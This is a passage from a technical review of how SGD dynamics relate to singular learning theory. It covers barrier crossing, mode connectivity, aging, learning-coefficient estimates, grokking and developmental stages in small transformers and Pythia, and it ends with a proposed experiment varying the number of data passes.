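where φ is the prior. A filter needs to store only n and the sum of the observations to track this singular posterior exactly, including both of its peaks. For a transformer, nobody has found a comparably small set of statistics. Without one, an exact filter would have to keep the training data and return to it at every update.

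## Slow relaxation, aging and mixing times

SGD can sample from a posterior only if it equilibrates before training stops, whereas an exact filter never has to reach equilibrium. The mixing time is the number of steps SGD needs for the distribution of its parameters to get close to the stationary distribution, wherever the run started.

Physicists call a process metastable when it equilibrates within one region long before it equilibrates across several. *Mixing times of Langevin dynamics for spiked matrix models* (2026) analyses one example, a noisy gradient process on a sphere in N dimensions whose stationary distribution splits into two halves. From any starting point, the process reaches a mixture of the two half-distributions in a time of order log N, but the proportions of the mixture depend on the starting point. The process can correct these proportions only by crossing between the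 halves, and the time for a crossing grows exponentially with N.

### Crossing a barrier

Suppose a ridge separates two regions, and its lowest pass is ΔL above the bottom of the region where the process starts. For gradient descent with Gaussian noise at temperature T, the Kramers–Arrhenius formula gives a mean escape time of about

τ₀ · exp(ΔL/T),

where τ₀ depends on the curvature of the loss. The posterior for n examples has temperature 1/n, so the exponent is nΔL. A barrier of 0.01 nats per example with one million examples gives exp(10,000), a number with more than 4,300 digits. Sampling at the inverse temperature 1/log n, as the LLC estimator does, reduces the exponent to about 724, which is still hopeless.

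SGD can have a much higher temperature than the posterior because its temperature depends on the learning rate and batch size. This temperature falls as the learning rate decays. The time to cross a loss barrier of height ΔL grows as exp(ΔL/T). If ΔL/T is 10 at the peak learning rate, this factor is about 22,000. Cutting the learning rate tenfold raises it to about 10⁴³, so the run stays in whatever region it has reached.

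In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) tested the formula on a three-layer linear network with 170 parameters. A penalty on large weights created a local minimum in which the network had learned only one of the two features in the data. The network learned both features in about 10 epochs when it started from random weights, but took about 5,500 when it started in that minimum. When they varied the learning rate η over a tenfold range at a fixed batch size b, the logarithm of the escape time rose linearly with b/η, as the formula predicts.

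The fitted barrier height was 0.15, although the lowest pass was only 0.003 high. Ersoy and Wiesner attribute the difference to the other 169 directions, but in the standard formula the curvature of those directions changes τ₀, not the slope of the line. If the temperature were exactly η/b, the exponent would be at least 1,920, too large for anyone to observe an escape, so the fitted height depends on another constant in the temperature. The straight line is therefore better evidence for barrier crossing than the fitted height.

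The formula assumes that the noise is equally strong everywhere. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes a result for SGD that replaces the loss with its logarithm, turning the exponential into a power law. This follows if the noise is proportional to the loss. The change matters for networks that fit their data almost perfectly. If the loss is 0.0001 in the basin and 0.01 at the pass, the exponent is about 21 times smaller than the standard formula gives. For a language model with losses of 2.50 and 2.51, the two formulas almost agree.

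### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Large networks may have few loss barriers to cross. In 2018, two research groups found curved paths of low loss between independently trained networks, although *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) points out that a straight line between the same networks often crosses a severe barrier.

Part of the straight-line barrier comes from symmetries. Reordering a transformer's attention heads, for instance, changes its weights but not its predictions, so two similar models can have their parts in different orders. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, learned transformations that align independently trained Pythia models. Alignment reduced the rise in loss between the models' weights from 6.28 to 0.18 nats at 160 million parameters and from 4.60 to 0.23 at one billion.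 The barrier also stayed low at 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B, a language model from a different developer.

Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, also let the path bend once, using GPT-2 models with about 30 million parameters trained on 983 million tokens. The bend lowered the barriers from 0.18–0.45 nats to 0.01–0.06 nats.

These barriers are small compared with the loss but very large at posterior temperature. With n = 983 million, a barrier of 0.01 nats gives an exponent of 9.8 million. An exponent of about one would require a barrier of a billionth of a nat. The measured values are upper limits, since a better path may exist, but we cannot conclude from them that a posterior sampler would cross.

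Zhang, Kim and colleagues prove that if a network with one hidden layer is wide enough, the solutions that fit the data exactly and satisfy a given optimizer's limit on weight size form a connected set. For a network with only two hidden neurons, they construct a problem in which every path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution reaches a loss of at least 1/2.

A path can be hard to follow even if the loss never rises along it. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) illustrates this with the loss ½g(y)x², where y runs along a valley and x across it. At temperature T, x has variance T/g(y), so the parameters have less room where the valley is narrow. Integrating over x leaves a density for y proportional to g(y)^(−1/2), as if y moved in a potential of (T/2) log g(y). The published formula omits the factor of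 one half.

This potential is proportional to T, so the temperature cancels when the potential is divided by T in the exponent. If the curvature doubles in 1,000 steep directions, the density in the narrow stretch is 2⁵⁰⁰ times lower at any temperature. Unlike a loss barrier, this obstacle doesn't grow with n. If the path has to pass through points whose LLC is higher by Δλ, the posterior density there falls as n^(−Δλ), which is still much slower than exponential decay in n.

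Di Carlo and colleagues looked for this effect in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Along low-loss paths between solutions, the curvature rose sharply away from the endpoints. When they started SGD partway along a path and repeatedly projected it back onto the path, it drifted to the nearer endpoint, even where that meant a higher loss. The drift was faster with smaller batches and larger learning rates, as expected of a force caused by noise. Without the projection, SGD left the path, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it is to travel between solutions by other routes.

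### Aging in a spin glass

Relaxation can also slow down as a system gets older, which physicists call aging. The standard example is a spin glass, a magnetic material whose atoms interact in random, conflicting ways. In a simplified version, the state is a point on an N-dimensional sphere, and the energy is a sum of products of three coordinates, with each product multiplied by a fixed random number. After sudden cooling, the energy falls as a power of time instead of exponentially.

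To detect aging, physicists compare the states at two times. If a is the system's age at the first measurement, the two-time displacement is

Δ(a, a + t) = average over coordinates of [wᵢ(a + t) − wᵢ(a)]².

In equilibrium, the typical distance between a system's states at times a and a + t depends only on the delay t. In an aging system, the delay needed to move a given distance grows with a. Correlations between the two states give the same information.

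Aging doesn't imply barriers, because a single parameter at a singular minimum can age without any, even when the gradient has no noise. In the earlier model y = w² + noise with a true w of zero, gradient flow gives w ≈ 1/(2√τ), where τ is the sum of the learning rates so far. Halving w therefore takes three times as long as the run has already lasted, whereas halving the distance to an ordinary quadratic minimum takes the same time at any age.

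An aging system can also be partly in equilibrium. *High-Dimensional Analysis of Gradient Flow for Extensive-Width Quadratic Neural Networks* (2026) describes the usual treatment, which splits the motion into a fast part that has equilibrated and a slow part that has not. The slow variables barely change on the timescale of the fast ones.

### Measurements on neural networks

Baity-Jesi, Sagun and colleagues (2018) applied this method to neural networks in *Comparing Dynamics*. They used SGD at a constant learning rate to train four architectures on standard image datasets: a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons, a fully connected network with three layers, a small convolutional network, and ResNet18, which has about 20 million weights. They recorded the loss and the two-time displacement on a logarithmic time scale.

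Training passed through three stages. The loss was roughly constant at first, then fell approximately in proportion to the logarithm of time, and finally approached zero. The networks aged during the second stage. In the third, the weights diffused near the bottom of the loss, and their displacement no longer depended on age once Baity-Jesi and colleagues divided it by the strength of the gradient noise. A spin glass, by contrast, keeps aging and remains stuck well above its lowest energy.

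Baity-Jesi and colleagues concluded that flat directions, not barriers, had slowed the networks down. The networks reached the lowest possible loss, which would take exponentially long if they had to cross large barriers. The network with one wide hidden layer also aged, although theory suggests that such networks have no barriers. With only 10 hidden neurons, that network's loss levelled off above zero and its displacement curves resembled those of a glass. The researchers conjectured a transition between an easy phase for overparameterized networks, which have enough parameters to fit their training data, and a glassy phase for smaller ones.

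A later study by Kerr Winter and Janssen (2024), *Glassy dynamics in deep neural networks*, supports this distinction. They trained networks with 4,830 to 34,522 weights to distinguish even from odd handwritten digits, then added noise of a chosen temperature. Overparameterized networks never aged. Smaller networks and those with a weight penalty aged at low temperatures. But no network showed the defining sign of a glass, a relaxation time that diverges at a temperature above zero.

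Different parts of a network can relax at very different speeds. *Liquid and solid layers in a thermal deep learning machine* (2025) simulated a deep network at a fixed temperature and found that its energy fell logarithmically and that it showed aging. In some layers, the correlation with an earlier state was still above 1/e at the end of a simulation lasting 500,000 time units.

The most relevant measurement on a transformer concerns grokking, in which a network fits its training data and generalizes only much later. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (Chan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained a one-layer transformer on modular arithmetic for 10,000 epochs. The distance its weights moved in 20 epochs fell from about 1 to 0.01 within the first 100 epochs, and to about 0.0001 by the end. The paper also split runs into copies with different small random perturbations. Copies that split at the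 start drifted apart in two steps, while copies that split after 100 or 1,000 epochs stayed almost identical for a long time.

Chan and colleagues interpret this as glassy arrest, but the comparison between copies is weak evidence for it. The perturbations had a standard deviation of 0.00001 per step, so pure diffusion would move each weight by only about 0.001 in 10,000 steps. Copies that split late could have stayed similar because training no longer amplified small differences. The sharp drop in movement is clearer evidence that training was slow. Earlier work on the same task found no large-scale barrier in loss or volume and attributed the delay to weak gradients.

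All these networks trained repeatedly on fixed data, and most could fit it. A language model trained for one pass usually can't fit its training data. OPEN-1B, for example, saw 250 tokens per parameter. If its training has similar stages, it stopped in the second, during the slow descent. It is also underparameterized by the definition above, so the finding that overparameterized networks don't become glassy may not apply to it. The low-loss paths between Pythia models are more direct evidence about language models.

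### Telling barriers from flat directions

Barriers and flat directions both produce long plateaus, but the optimizer's settings affect the two kinds of plateau differently. The table applies the earlier formulas for SGD with small steps, where ℓ is the distance the parameters have to travel, g is the slope and c is the variance of the single-example gradient.

| Obstacle | Steps needed | Halving the learning rate | Doubling the batch size |
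|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier of height ΔL | τ₀ exp(ΔL/T) | Squares the exponential factor | Squares the exponential factor |
| Gentle slope | ℓ/(ηg) | Doubles the time | No change |
| Level valley, crossed by diffusion | bℓ²/(η²c) | Quadruples the time | Doubles the time |

Training longer helps when the loss slopes gently, as does using an optimizer such as Adam, which takes larger steps in flat directions. Neither helps much with a high barrier. More noise can carry the parameters over the barrier, or one can start several runs from different random weights. Some Bayesian methods use several runs, sampling around each of the independently trained networks.

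This test could help settle the dispute over grokking, which Ersoy and Wiesner attribute to barriers and Chan and colleagues attribute to slow relaxation without large-scale barriers. Chan and colleagues shortened the delay by swapping randomly chosen weights within a layer, and large Gaussian noise worked about as well. These results alone may not settle the dispute, because either method could help a network cross a barrier or move along a level valley.

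### Langevin dynamics along a set of minima

Once a network has reached a connected set of minima, noise can move it along the set. Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, asks where it goes. The starting point is the equation

dw = −s∇V(w) dt + √2 dB,

where V is an analytic loss with a minimum of zero, B is Brownian motion and s sets the strength of the loss relative to the noise. The stationary density is proportional to exp(−sV), so s plays the role of the sampling scale nβ. Larsson starts the process at a point where V is zero and lets s go to infinity, which confines it to the set of exact minima.

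The earlier loss w₁²w₂⁴ shows what happens. It is zero along both axes. At a typical point on the w₂ axis, the loss rises as w₁² to either side, so the LLC is 1/2. On the w₁ axis it rises as w₂⁴, and the LLC is 1/4. Suppose the process starts on the w₂ axis at w₂ = 1. The coordinate w₁ fluctuates quickly around zero, and sV averages 1/2. The average force on w₂ is then −2/w₂, so

dw₂ = −(2/w₂) dt + √2 dB.

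The pull towards the origin grows without limit as w₂ shrinks, and the process reaches the origin after an average time of 1/2. It then moves onto the w₁ axis and stays there. The noise has moved it from minima with an LLC of 1/2 to minima with the same loss and an LLC of 1/4. This pull is the force that Di Carlo and colleagues describe, acting near a point where the valley becomes infinitely wide.

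For a general analytic loss, Larsson divides the set of minima into strata, each containing the points with the same LLC λ and multiplicity m. An integral called a Dirichlet form determines how the process moves. Larsson proves that this integral, multiplied by s^λ (log s)^(1−m), converges to an integral over one stratum. The result suggests that the process moves around within a stratum until it reaches a more singular one, and then does not return. It would end in the most singular stratum that it can reach by moving continuously through the minima.

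Larsson has not proved that the process itself converges to this limit, or that the motions on different strata join into a single process. The theory also requires symmetric noise that is equally strong in every direction. SGD noise is usually stronger where the loss is steeper, which can change the result. If the noise covariance is proportional to the curvature, w₁ has a constant variance v, and the average force on w₂ becomes −4v·w₂³. This force still points towards the origin but fades as w₂ shrinks, so in this approximation w₂ never reaches it.

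The process matches one-pass training even less well, because it starts at an exact minimum of the loss on a fixed dataset, while a language model's loss is still falling. Larsson asks whether a similar theory could cover near-minima, which would be more relevant to pretraining.

### Equilibrium across regions and within one

Internal model selection compares the posterior mass of different regions. For SGD to reproduce it, the time a run spends in each region, or the share of runs that end there, has to match that mass, which requires equilibrium across regions. A single move from a worse region to a better one doesn't require this equilibrium, but its timing depends on barriers and noise as well as on free energies. Watanabe's λ/n law also describes the whole posterior, so it may not hold for a run trapped in a region with little posterior mass.

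Larsson's result gives a reason why noise would favour a lower LLC among connected minima of equal loss. It doesn't cover regions separated by a barrier, or the trade-off between a lower loss and a higher LLC.

Claims about local geometry require equilibrium only within one region. For an LLC estimate, the sampler has to reach that equilibrium, but the optimizer need not have done so. Hitchcock and Hoogland argue that research on samplers should concentrate on this local task. It can still be slow, because the flattest directions equilibrate last. Hennick and De Baerdemacker also make a local claim when they derive a tempered posterior for late SGD, but their claim requires the optimizer to equilibrate.

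We can use local measurements to compare regions even when no process moves between them. The earlier free-energy calculation compared the pentagon and hexagon in Chen and colleagues' autoencoder this way.

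## Whether findings from small repeated-data models carry over to language models

The results that fit singular learning theory best come from very small models that train on the same examples thousands of times. Researchers can sometimes calculate the learning coefficient λ of such a model exactly, but they have no exact value to check estimates against for a language model partway through one pass. A result from a small model should carry over only if its explanation doesn't rely on something pretraining lacks, such as a training set small enough to memorize, a true minimum, or a posterior in equilibrium.

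Repetition does not cleanly separate the toy models from the language models. Hoogland and colleagues trained both of their small transformers for a single pass, so the developmental stages they found did not depend on repeated data. The Pythia models were also trained for close to one pass. According to *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026), the 160-million and 410-million-parameter versions were trained on about 300 billion tokens in 143,000 steps. That is just under one pass through the Pile, or about 1.5 passes through its deduplicated version. The Pythia-1B run that Ji and colleagues studied used the Pile and also ended at step 143,000.

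The comparison should include three less familiar sets of experiments. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, trained hundreds of networks on modular addition. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, re-examined Hoogland and colleagues' language model with a newer method. In *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland told Filan about another study of the same model.

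| Study | Parameters | Passes over the data | Exact λ known? | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, superposition autoencoder | 18 | 4,500 to 5,000 | Yes, for several solutions | Loss falls in steps as the LLC estimate rises |
| *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* | 162,816 | Many, over at most 2,809 pairs | Only a generic formula | LLC estimate peaks, then falls as the network generalizes |
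| Lakkapragada, modular addition | Small network | Many, over about 1,124 pairs | No | Weak link between free energy and time to generalize |
| Hoogland and colleagues, in-context regression | 51,717 | One | No | Five stages; Hessian statistics show one of the four boundaries |
| Hoogland and colleagues, language model | 3.4 million | One | No | Five stages, the first four in all five seeds |
| Refined LLCs, described to Filan | 3.4 million | One | No | Types of attention head develop differently |
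| Wang and colleagues, susceptibilities | 3.4 million | One | No | Token patterns separate during training |
| Ji and colleagues, Pythia-1B | 1 billion | Just under one | No | Geometry and causal effects change together, mostly as a shared trend |

### The superposition autoencoder

The autoencoder that Chen and colleagues analysed has 12 weights and 6 biases. In the pentagon solution, the network ignores one of the six features, so the two weights and the bias for that feature can vary within limits without changing the loss. The hexagon solution uses all six features, which lowers the loss but fixes those three parameters, raising λ from 7 to 8.5.

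Chen and colleagues started one set of SGD runs near a square solution so that the runs would pass several high-loss critical points. They started another set, of 400 runs, from samples of the posterior for 100 examples. The loss plateaued at the values of known solutions, and solutions with lower loss had higher LLC estimates. The estimates for the most degenerate solutions were negative without further tuning, so only their order is informative.

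This pattern doesn't require repeated data. The solutions are critical points of the population loss, and 1,000 examples are plenty for 18 parameters, so many passes over them resemble training on fresh examples. One-pass SGD with small steps should slow down near the same points. The pattern doesn't require an equilibrated posterior either, because SGD lowers the loss, and in this model the solutions with lower loss fix more of the parameters.

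The Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, that SGD's transitions have counterparts in the posterior, is a stronger claim. Chen and colleagues' analysis supports it for all but two of the transitions they observed and was inconclusive for those two.

We should therefore still expect the staircase pattern when this autoencoder is trained in one pass. For language models, the pattern has not been tested as a claim about λ, because their checkpoints have no λ, and a rising LLC estimate can simply reflect the falling loss.

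### Grokking on modular addition

In grokking, the learning coefficient seems to change in the opposite direction. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* describes two-layer networks with a quadratic activation that learn to add numbers modulo 53. Training accuracy soon approached 100%, while validation accuracy stayed low for a long time. The estimated local learning coefficient, which used only training data, rose to a peak and then fell as validation accuracy climbed. The reported curves are averages over 100 seeds.

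The proposed explanation is that two kinds of solution fit the training set almost perfectly, and the posterior favours the kind that generalizes, because its LLC is lower. The delay comes from the optimizer, and the paper explicitly does not equate sample size with training time.

An estimate of the Hessian's trace followed the LLC closely until the end of the transition. The two diverged only later, when the trace rose while the LLC kept falling. Measuring ordinary curvature would therefore have revealed the transition about as well, which weakens the case for a specifically singular effect.

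The formula for the final solution also gives a λ close to the classical value of d/2, where d is the number of parameters. With K hidden neurons and modulus p, each neuron has 3p weights, and one rescaling of them leaves the output unchanged, so λ is ½K(3p − 1). For p = 53 and K = 1,024 this is 80,896, which is 0.6% below d/2. The final estimates of λ grew linearly with both p and K, as the formula predicts, but d/2 predicts almost the same growth.

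The paper's formula for the memorizing solution gives an LLC of at most ½pK, or 27,136 for the same network. That is lower than the value for the generalizing solution, although the measured LLC estimate fell as the network went from memorizing to generalizing. The two formula values are not comparable because the memorizing formula treats the input weights as frozen and counts only the output weights. The evidence that the network moves to a lower LLC therefore comes from the measurements, not the formulas.

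This explanation depends on repeated data. Addition modulo 53 has only 2,809 possible pairs, so with batches of 128 even the full set lasts only 22 updates. Because the same pairs keep coming back, the network can lower its training loss by memorizing the answers. When every batch contains only new pairs, memorizing earlier ones does not help with the next batch, so the memorizing solution no longer achieves the same training loss as the general one.

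We should not expect grokking of this kind across a whole one-pass pretraining run. It could still happen on sources that developers repeat many times, or on text with many near-copies, but none of these experiments tests that.

Lakkapragada asked whether the free energy also predicts how long grokking takes. Of 500 networks trained on 40% of the pairs, 168 grokked. The logarithm of the delay was related to the change in estimated free energy, but the fit was weak. The published formula implies a positive slope at positive temperature, but Lakkapragada counts a negative slope as support. A rate law for crossing a barrier should also depend on the barrier's height, which these experiments did not measure. A second test, on 60 superposition models, was inconclusive because the sign of the slope depended on how Lakkapragada detected transitions.

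One of Lakkapragada's simpler experiments may be more informative about language models. Lakkapragada fitted polynomials to 500 examples with inputs between −1 and 1, or in a narrower range. The LLC estimates fell below half the number of coefficients, which is the value for a regular model. Two different polynomials never agree on a whole interval, which contradicts Lakkapragada's suggestion that limiting the inputs makes different coefficients equivalent.

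Shallow directions are a better explanation. If inputs lie between −0.5 and 0.5, changing the coefficient of x²⁰ by one changes the output by less than a millionth, so this has little effect on a sampler at finite settings. At the highest degrees, 500 examples are also too few to determine some combinations of coefficients. The first effect doesn't require repeated data, a minimum or equilibrium between regions, so we should expect it in language models too. Pythia's curvature spectrum, which has no gap between steep and flat directions, is consistent with this.

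### Developmental stages in one-pass transformers

Hoogland and colleagues trained their language model on 50,000 batches of 100 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long. They held the learning rate constant, so changes in it cannot explain the stages. They placed a stage boundary wherever the smoothed LLC curve levelled off, then looked for changes in the model's behaviour and internal structure.

The first stage ended at step 900. By then the model's predictions were within 0.3 nats of the best possible prediction from the current token alone. From then until step 6,500, it learned common sequences of three and four tokens and began to use information about position.

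The induction circuit formed over two further stages, which ended at steps 8,500 and 17,000. This circuit lets a model continue a repeated phrase. One attention head marks which token came before each position, and another finds the earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change in the fifth stage. The first four stages appeared in all five seeds, but in three seeds the fifth stage split into two.

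The number of stages is partly a matter of convention. Hoogland and colleagues note that it depends on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing, the tolerance for a plateau and the use of logarithmic time. The agreement across seeds and the match with changes in behaviour are better evidence for the stages, though the match is not exact. A one-layer model also began to use position at step 900, when its LLC curve was already at its second boundary rather than its first.

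The plateau at the end of the first stage may be less pronounced in ordinary language models. The small model had a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens instead of the usual 50,000, so individual pairs of tokens were more frequent. Hoogland and colleagues suspect that this made the plateau more pronounced.

The experiment shows that a language model with 3.4 million parameters can learn in stages during one-pass training, but not that internal model selection causes the stages. An optimizer can also learn frequent patterns before rare ones without reaching a local minimum or equilibrium.

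The second model, which learned linear regression from examples in its input, was trained on 128 million fresh sequences. It first learned to predict without using the examples, then learned to use them between steps 1,000 and 40,000.

The LLC estimate fell between steps 40,000 and 320,000. Many weights in the normalization layers shrank to zero over the same period, although training included no weight decay. The outputs then became insensitive to other parameters, which may account for part of the fall. A falling LLC estimate alone is therefore not a sign that a network is recovering from memorization.

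The theory of posterior transitions does not readily explain this fall. At equal loss, the posterior gives more weight to solutions with a lower LLC, but Hoogland and colleagues point out that an ideal posterior would not have concentrated on the more complex solution beforehand. They do not fully explain the fall, but suggest that differences between Bayesian inference and gradient-based training may be responsible.

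Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with Hessian statistics only in the regression model, where the Hessian statistics missed three of the four boundaries. But in the grokking experiments, the Hessian's trace followed the LLC through the main transition. Whether the LLC adds information beyond curvature therefore depends on the model, the stage of training and the sampler's settings, and the regression result alone doesn't show that it does so in language models.

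Hoogland and colleagues trained regression models on different numbers of distinct linear functions. Every model first moved towards the best prediction possible without using the examples in its context. This first stage therefore also occurs when the functions repeat, but repeating functions differs from training repeatedly on identical sequences.

### Refined coefficients and susceptibilities

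A whole-model LLC cannot show which part of a network has changed. A refined LLC can be estimated by sampling only one attention head's weights while holding the rest fixed, or by measuring the loss on a different dataset. Hoogland told Filan that heads with different roles had distinct LLC curves over training. On data with a lot of computer code, the estimates for the two induction heads rose and separated, and further analysis suggested that one of them specialized in punctuation and syntax.

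The same method helped researchers find a new circuit. They measured loss relative to a one-layer model, which served as a reference for predictions from common token sequences. In the first layer, the refined LLC for this loss peaked after the second stage and then fell, while in the second layer it kept rising. This suggested that information about token sequences was moving between layers.

To check, the researchers removed the outputs that particular first-layer heads sent to a second-layer head. They found that the two layers had to work in combination to match nested brackets and quotation marks.

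These interventions are better evidence for the circuit than the LLC curves are, because they don't depend on a minimum or a posterior. The researchers used the refined LLC to help decide where to look. Hoogland also told Filan that techniques from outside singular learning theory could probably sort the heads into the same groups.

Wang and colleagues used susceptibilities, which connect each component with particular tokens. They sample weights around a checkpoint and record two quantities: the rise in the overall loss caused by changing one component, and the loss on a token y in context x minus the overall loss. The susceptibility is minus the covariance of the two. It is negative if changes to the component that raise the overall loss tend to raise the loss on y even more, in which case the component probably helps to predict y.

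The model has 16 attention heads, so each token in context has a vector of 16 susceptibilities. Wang and colleagues projected these vectors onto a two-dimensional map at several checkpoints. Tokens that continue a repeated phrase separated from the others as the induction circuit formed. Another group contained spaces and newlines, which led them to identify a previously unnoticed structure for counting spacing tokens. The overall layout was similar across four seeds.

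A single direction, in which the heads respond together, accounted for 98.8% of the variance in the vectors at step 900 and 95.2% at the end, so only the small remainder distinguished one head from another. Spacing tokens may also be prominent partly because the small vocabulary leaves many spaces as separate tokens.

Researchers have made these measurements in one-pass training and found consistent patterns, so in that sense the measurements carry over. They require the sampler to represent the neighbourhood of a checkpoint well, but they do not require the optimizer to be in equilibrium. The theory would be cleaner if the checkpoint were a true minimum. The Pythia-1B experiments also show that keeping the sampler local is harder in a larger model.

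### A bracket circuit in Pythia

Work by Urdshals and colleagues on Pythia models shows that researchers can run LLC and susceptibility methods on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. But Ji and colleagues object that earlier studies of models this large had no independently identified mechanism to compare with the estimates. A plausible change in an LLC curve is hard to interpret without such a mechanism.

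To provide a mechanism, they studied the bracket task, in which Pythia-1B must close the most recently opened bracket first. Using interventions alone, they identified 26 of the model's 144 components as a circuit. Deleting the part of the circuit's signal that encodes the stack of open brackets reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Deleting random signals of the same dimension left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%.

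They then tracked each component's causal effect and Fisher trace across 154 checkpoints. The causal effect is how much the predictions changed when they set the component's output to zero. The Fisher trace is the total curvature of the loss, measured against the checkpoint's own predictions. After they controlled for the model's loss, the scale of its weights and the training step, changes in the two measures between neighbouring checkpoints had a median rank correlation of 0.51. The correlation was positive for 97% of the components.

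Most of this agreement reflects a trend across the whole model. When Ji and colleagues replaced each component's causal effect with the median effect of all components, the correlation was still 0.50. It was 0.26 when they used the effect of another component chosen at random. The median correlation between the Fisher traces of two components was 0.91. Components outside the circuit had a median correlation of 0.49 between geometry and effect, not far below the circuit's 0.56.

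Another measure, the curvature of the loss when one rescales the component's output, was much more specific to each component. Its changes had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in causal effect. This is not very surprising, because removing a component amounts to rescaling its output to zero. Once Ji and colleagues controlled for this measure, the correlation for the Fisher trace dropped to 0.07.

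The count of curved directions is closer to what an LLC estimate is meant to measure. At t/γ = 1,000,000, changes in the count had a median correlation of 0.47 with changes in causal effect for components outside the circuit, but only 0.09 for those inside it. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component becomes more important by strengthening directions that are already counted. An LLC-like count can therefore miss increases in the importance of the components that perform the task.

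Redundancy causes a similar problem. The eight heads in the first layer partly substitute for one another, so removing all of them together does far more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone. Changes in the sum of their Fisher traces correlated at 0.71 with changes in the summed effects of removing each head alone, but at only 0.03 with changes in the effect of removing all eight together.

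These comparisons don't require repeated data or an equilibrated optimizer, and the chosen loss makes every checkpoint an exact minimum. They show some connection between local geometry and causal effects in a nearly one-pass language model. However, the component-specific part of the correlation is much weaker than the headline correlation. The evidence also comes from one model and one synthetic task, and agreement is much weaker on natural text.

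### Varying only the number of passes

The toy models differ from Pythia in size, architecture, task and optimizer as well as in repetition, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of repeated data. A controlled experiment could use Hoogland and colleagues' language model, keeping its initial weights, batch size, learning rate and 50,000 updates. Only the number of distinct sequences would change:

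| Distinct sequences | Passes | Sequences processed |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000,000 | 1 | 5,000,000 |
| 1,250,000 | 4 | 5,000,000 |
| 312,500 | 16 | 5,000,000 |
| 50,000 | 100 | 5,000,000 |

Each smaller dataset should be a random sample of the largest, and the order of the examples should change on every pass. Running the experiment with several seeds and samples would separate the effect of repetition from chance.

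The induction circuit would provide a clear test. In the original run, it formed between steps 6,500 and 17,000, after 650,000 to 1.7 million distinct sequences. If it needs that many distinct sequences, it cannot form in the run with only 312,500. If the number of updates determines when it forms, it should appear at about the same step in both runs. Memorization should be limited, because 312,500 sequences still provide about 95 tokens per parameter.

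The second outcome would rule out the idea that the number of distinct examples determines when this transition happens. It would not rule out every Bayesian account, since a posterior might favour the circuit after far fewer examples than SGD takes to form it. Shrinking the training set until the circuit no longer forms would give a rough threshold to compare with the number of examples at which the posterior starts to favour the circuit.

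At each checkpoint, researchers should estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) on both the repeated training text and fresh text, using the same sampler settings. In the one-pass run, the two estimates should nearly agree. If the LLC rose and then fell only on repeated text, that would support the memorization explanation of grokking. Comparing checkpoints with the same held-out loss would help separate a change in geometry from ordinary training progress.

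The experiment would require a modest amount of compute. Hoogland and colleagues trained one model in about six GPU-hours, so 20 runs (five seeds for each of the four training sets) would take about 120 GPU-hours. Their full set of LLC estimates for one model took another 200 GPU-hours, but a version with fewer chains took about two TPU-hours per run.

A similar experiment on modular addition would need a larger modulus. With p = 997 there are 994,009 pairs, enough for about 7,766 batches of 128 without a repeat. One network could train on each pair once while another made many passes over a small subset, with the same number of updates. On fresh pairs, training accuracy measured before each update estimates accuracy on unseen pairs, so the long gap between the two that defines grokking could not occur. The LLC estimate might still rise and fall, as it does in the one-pass regression model,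 which would mean that the peak does not require memorization.

Levine calls it "a central open question" whether the theory's geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent selects. These experiments would address part of that question by testing whether the order and timing of solutions depend on distinct examples or on updates. Repeating them at half the learning rate would help show whether timing depends on the number of updates or on the total distance the optimizer can travel.
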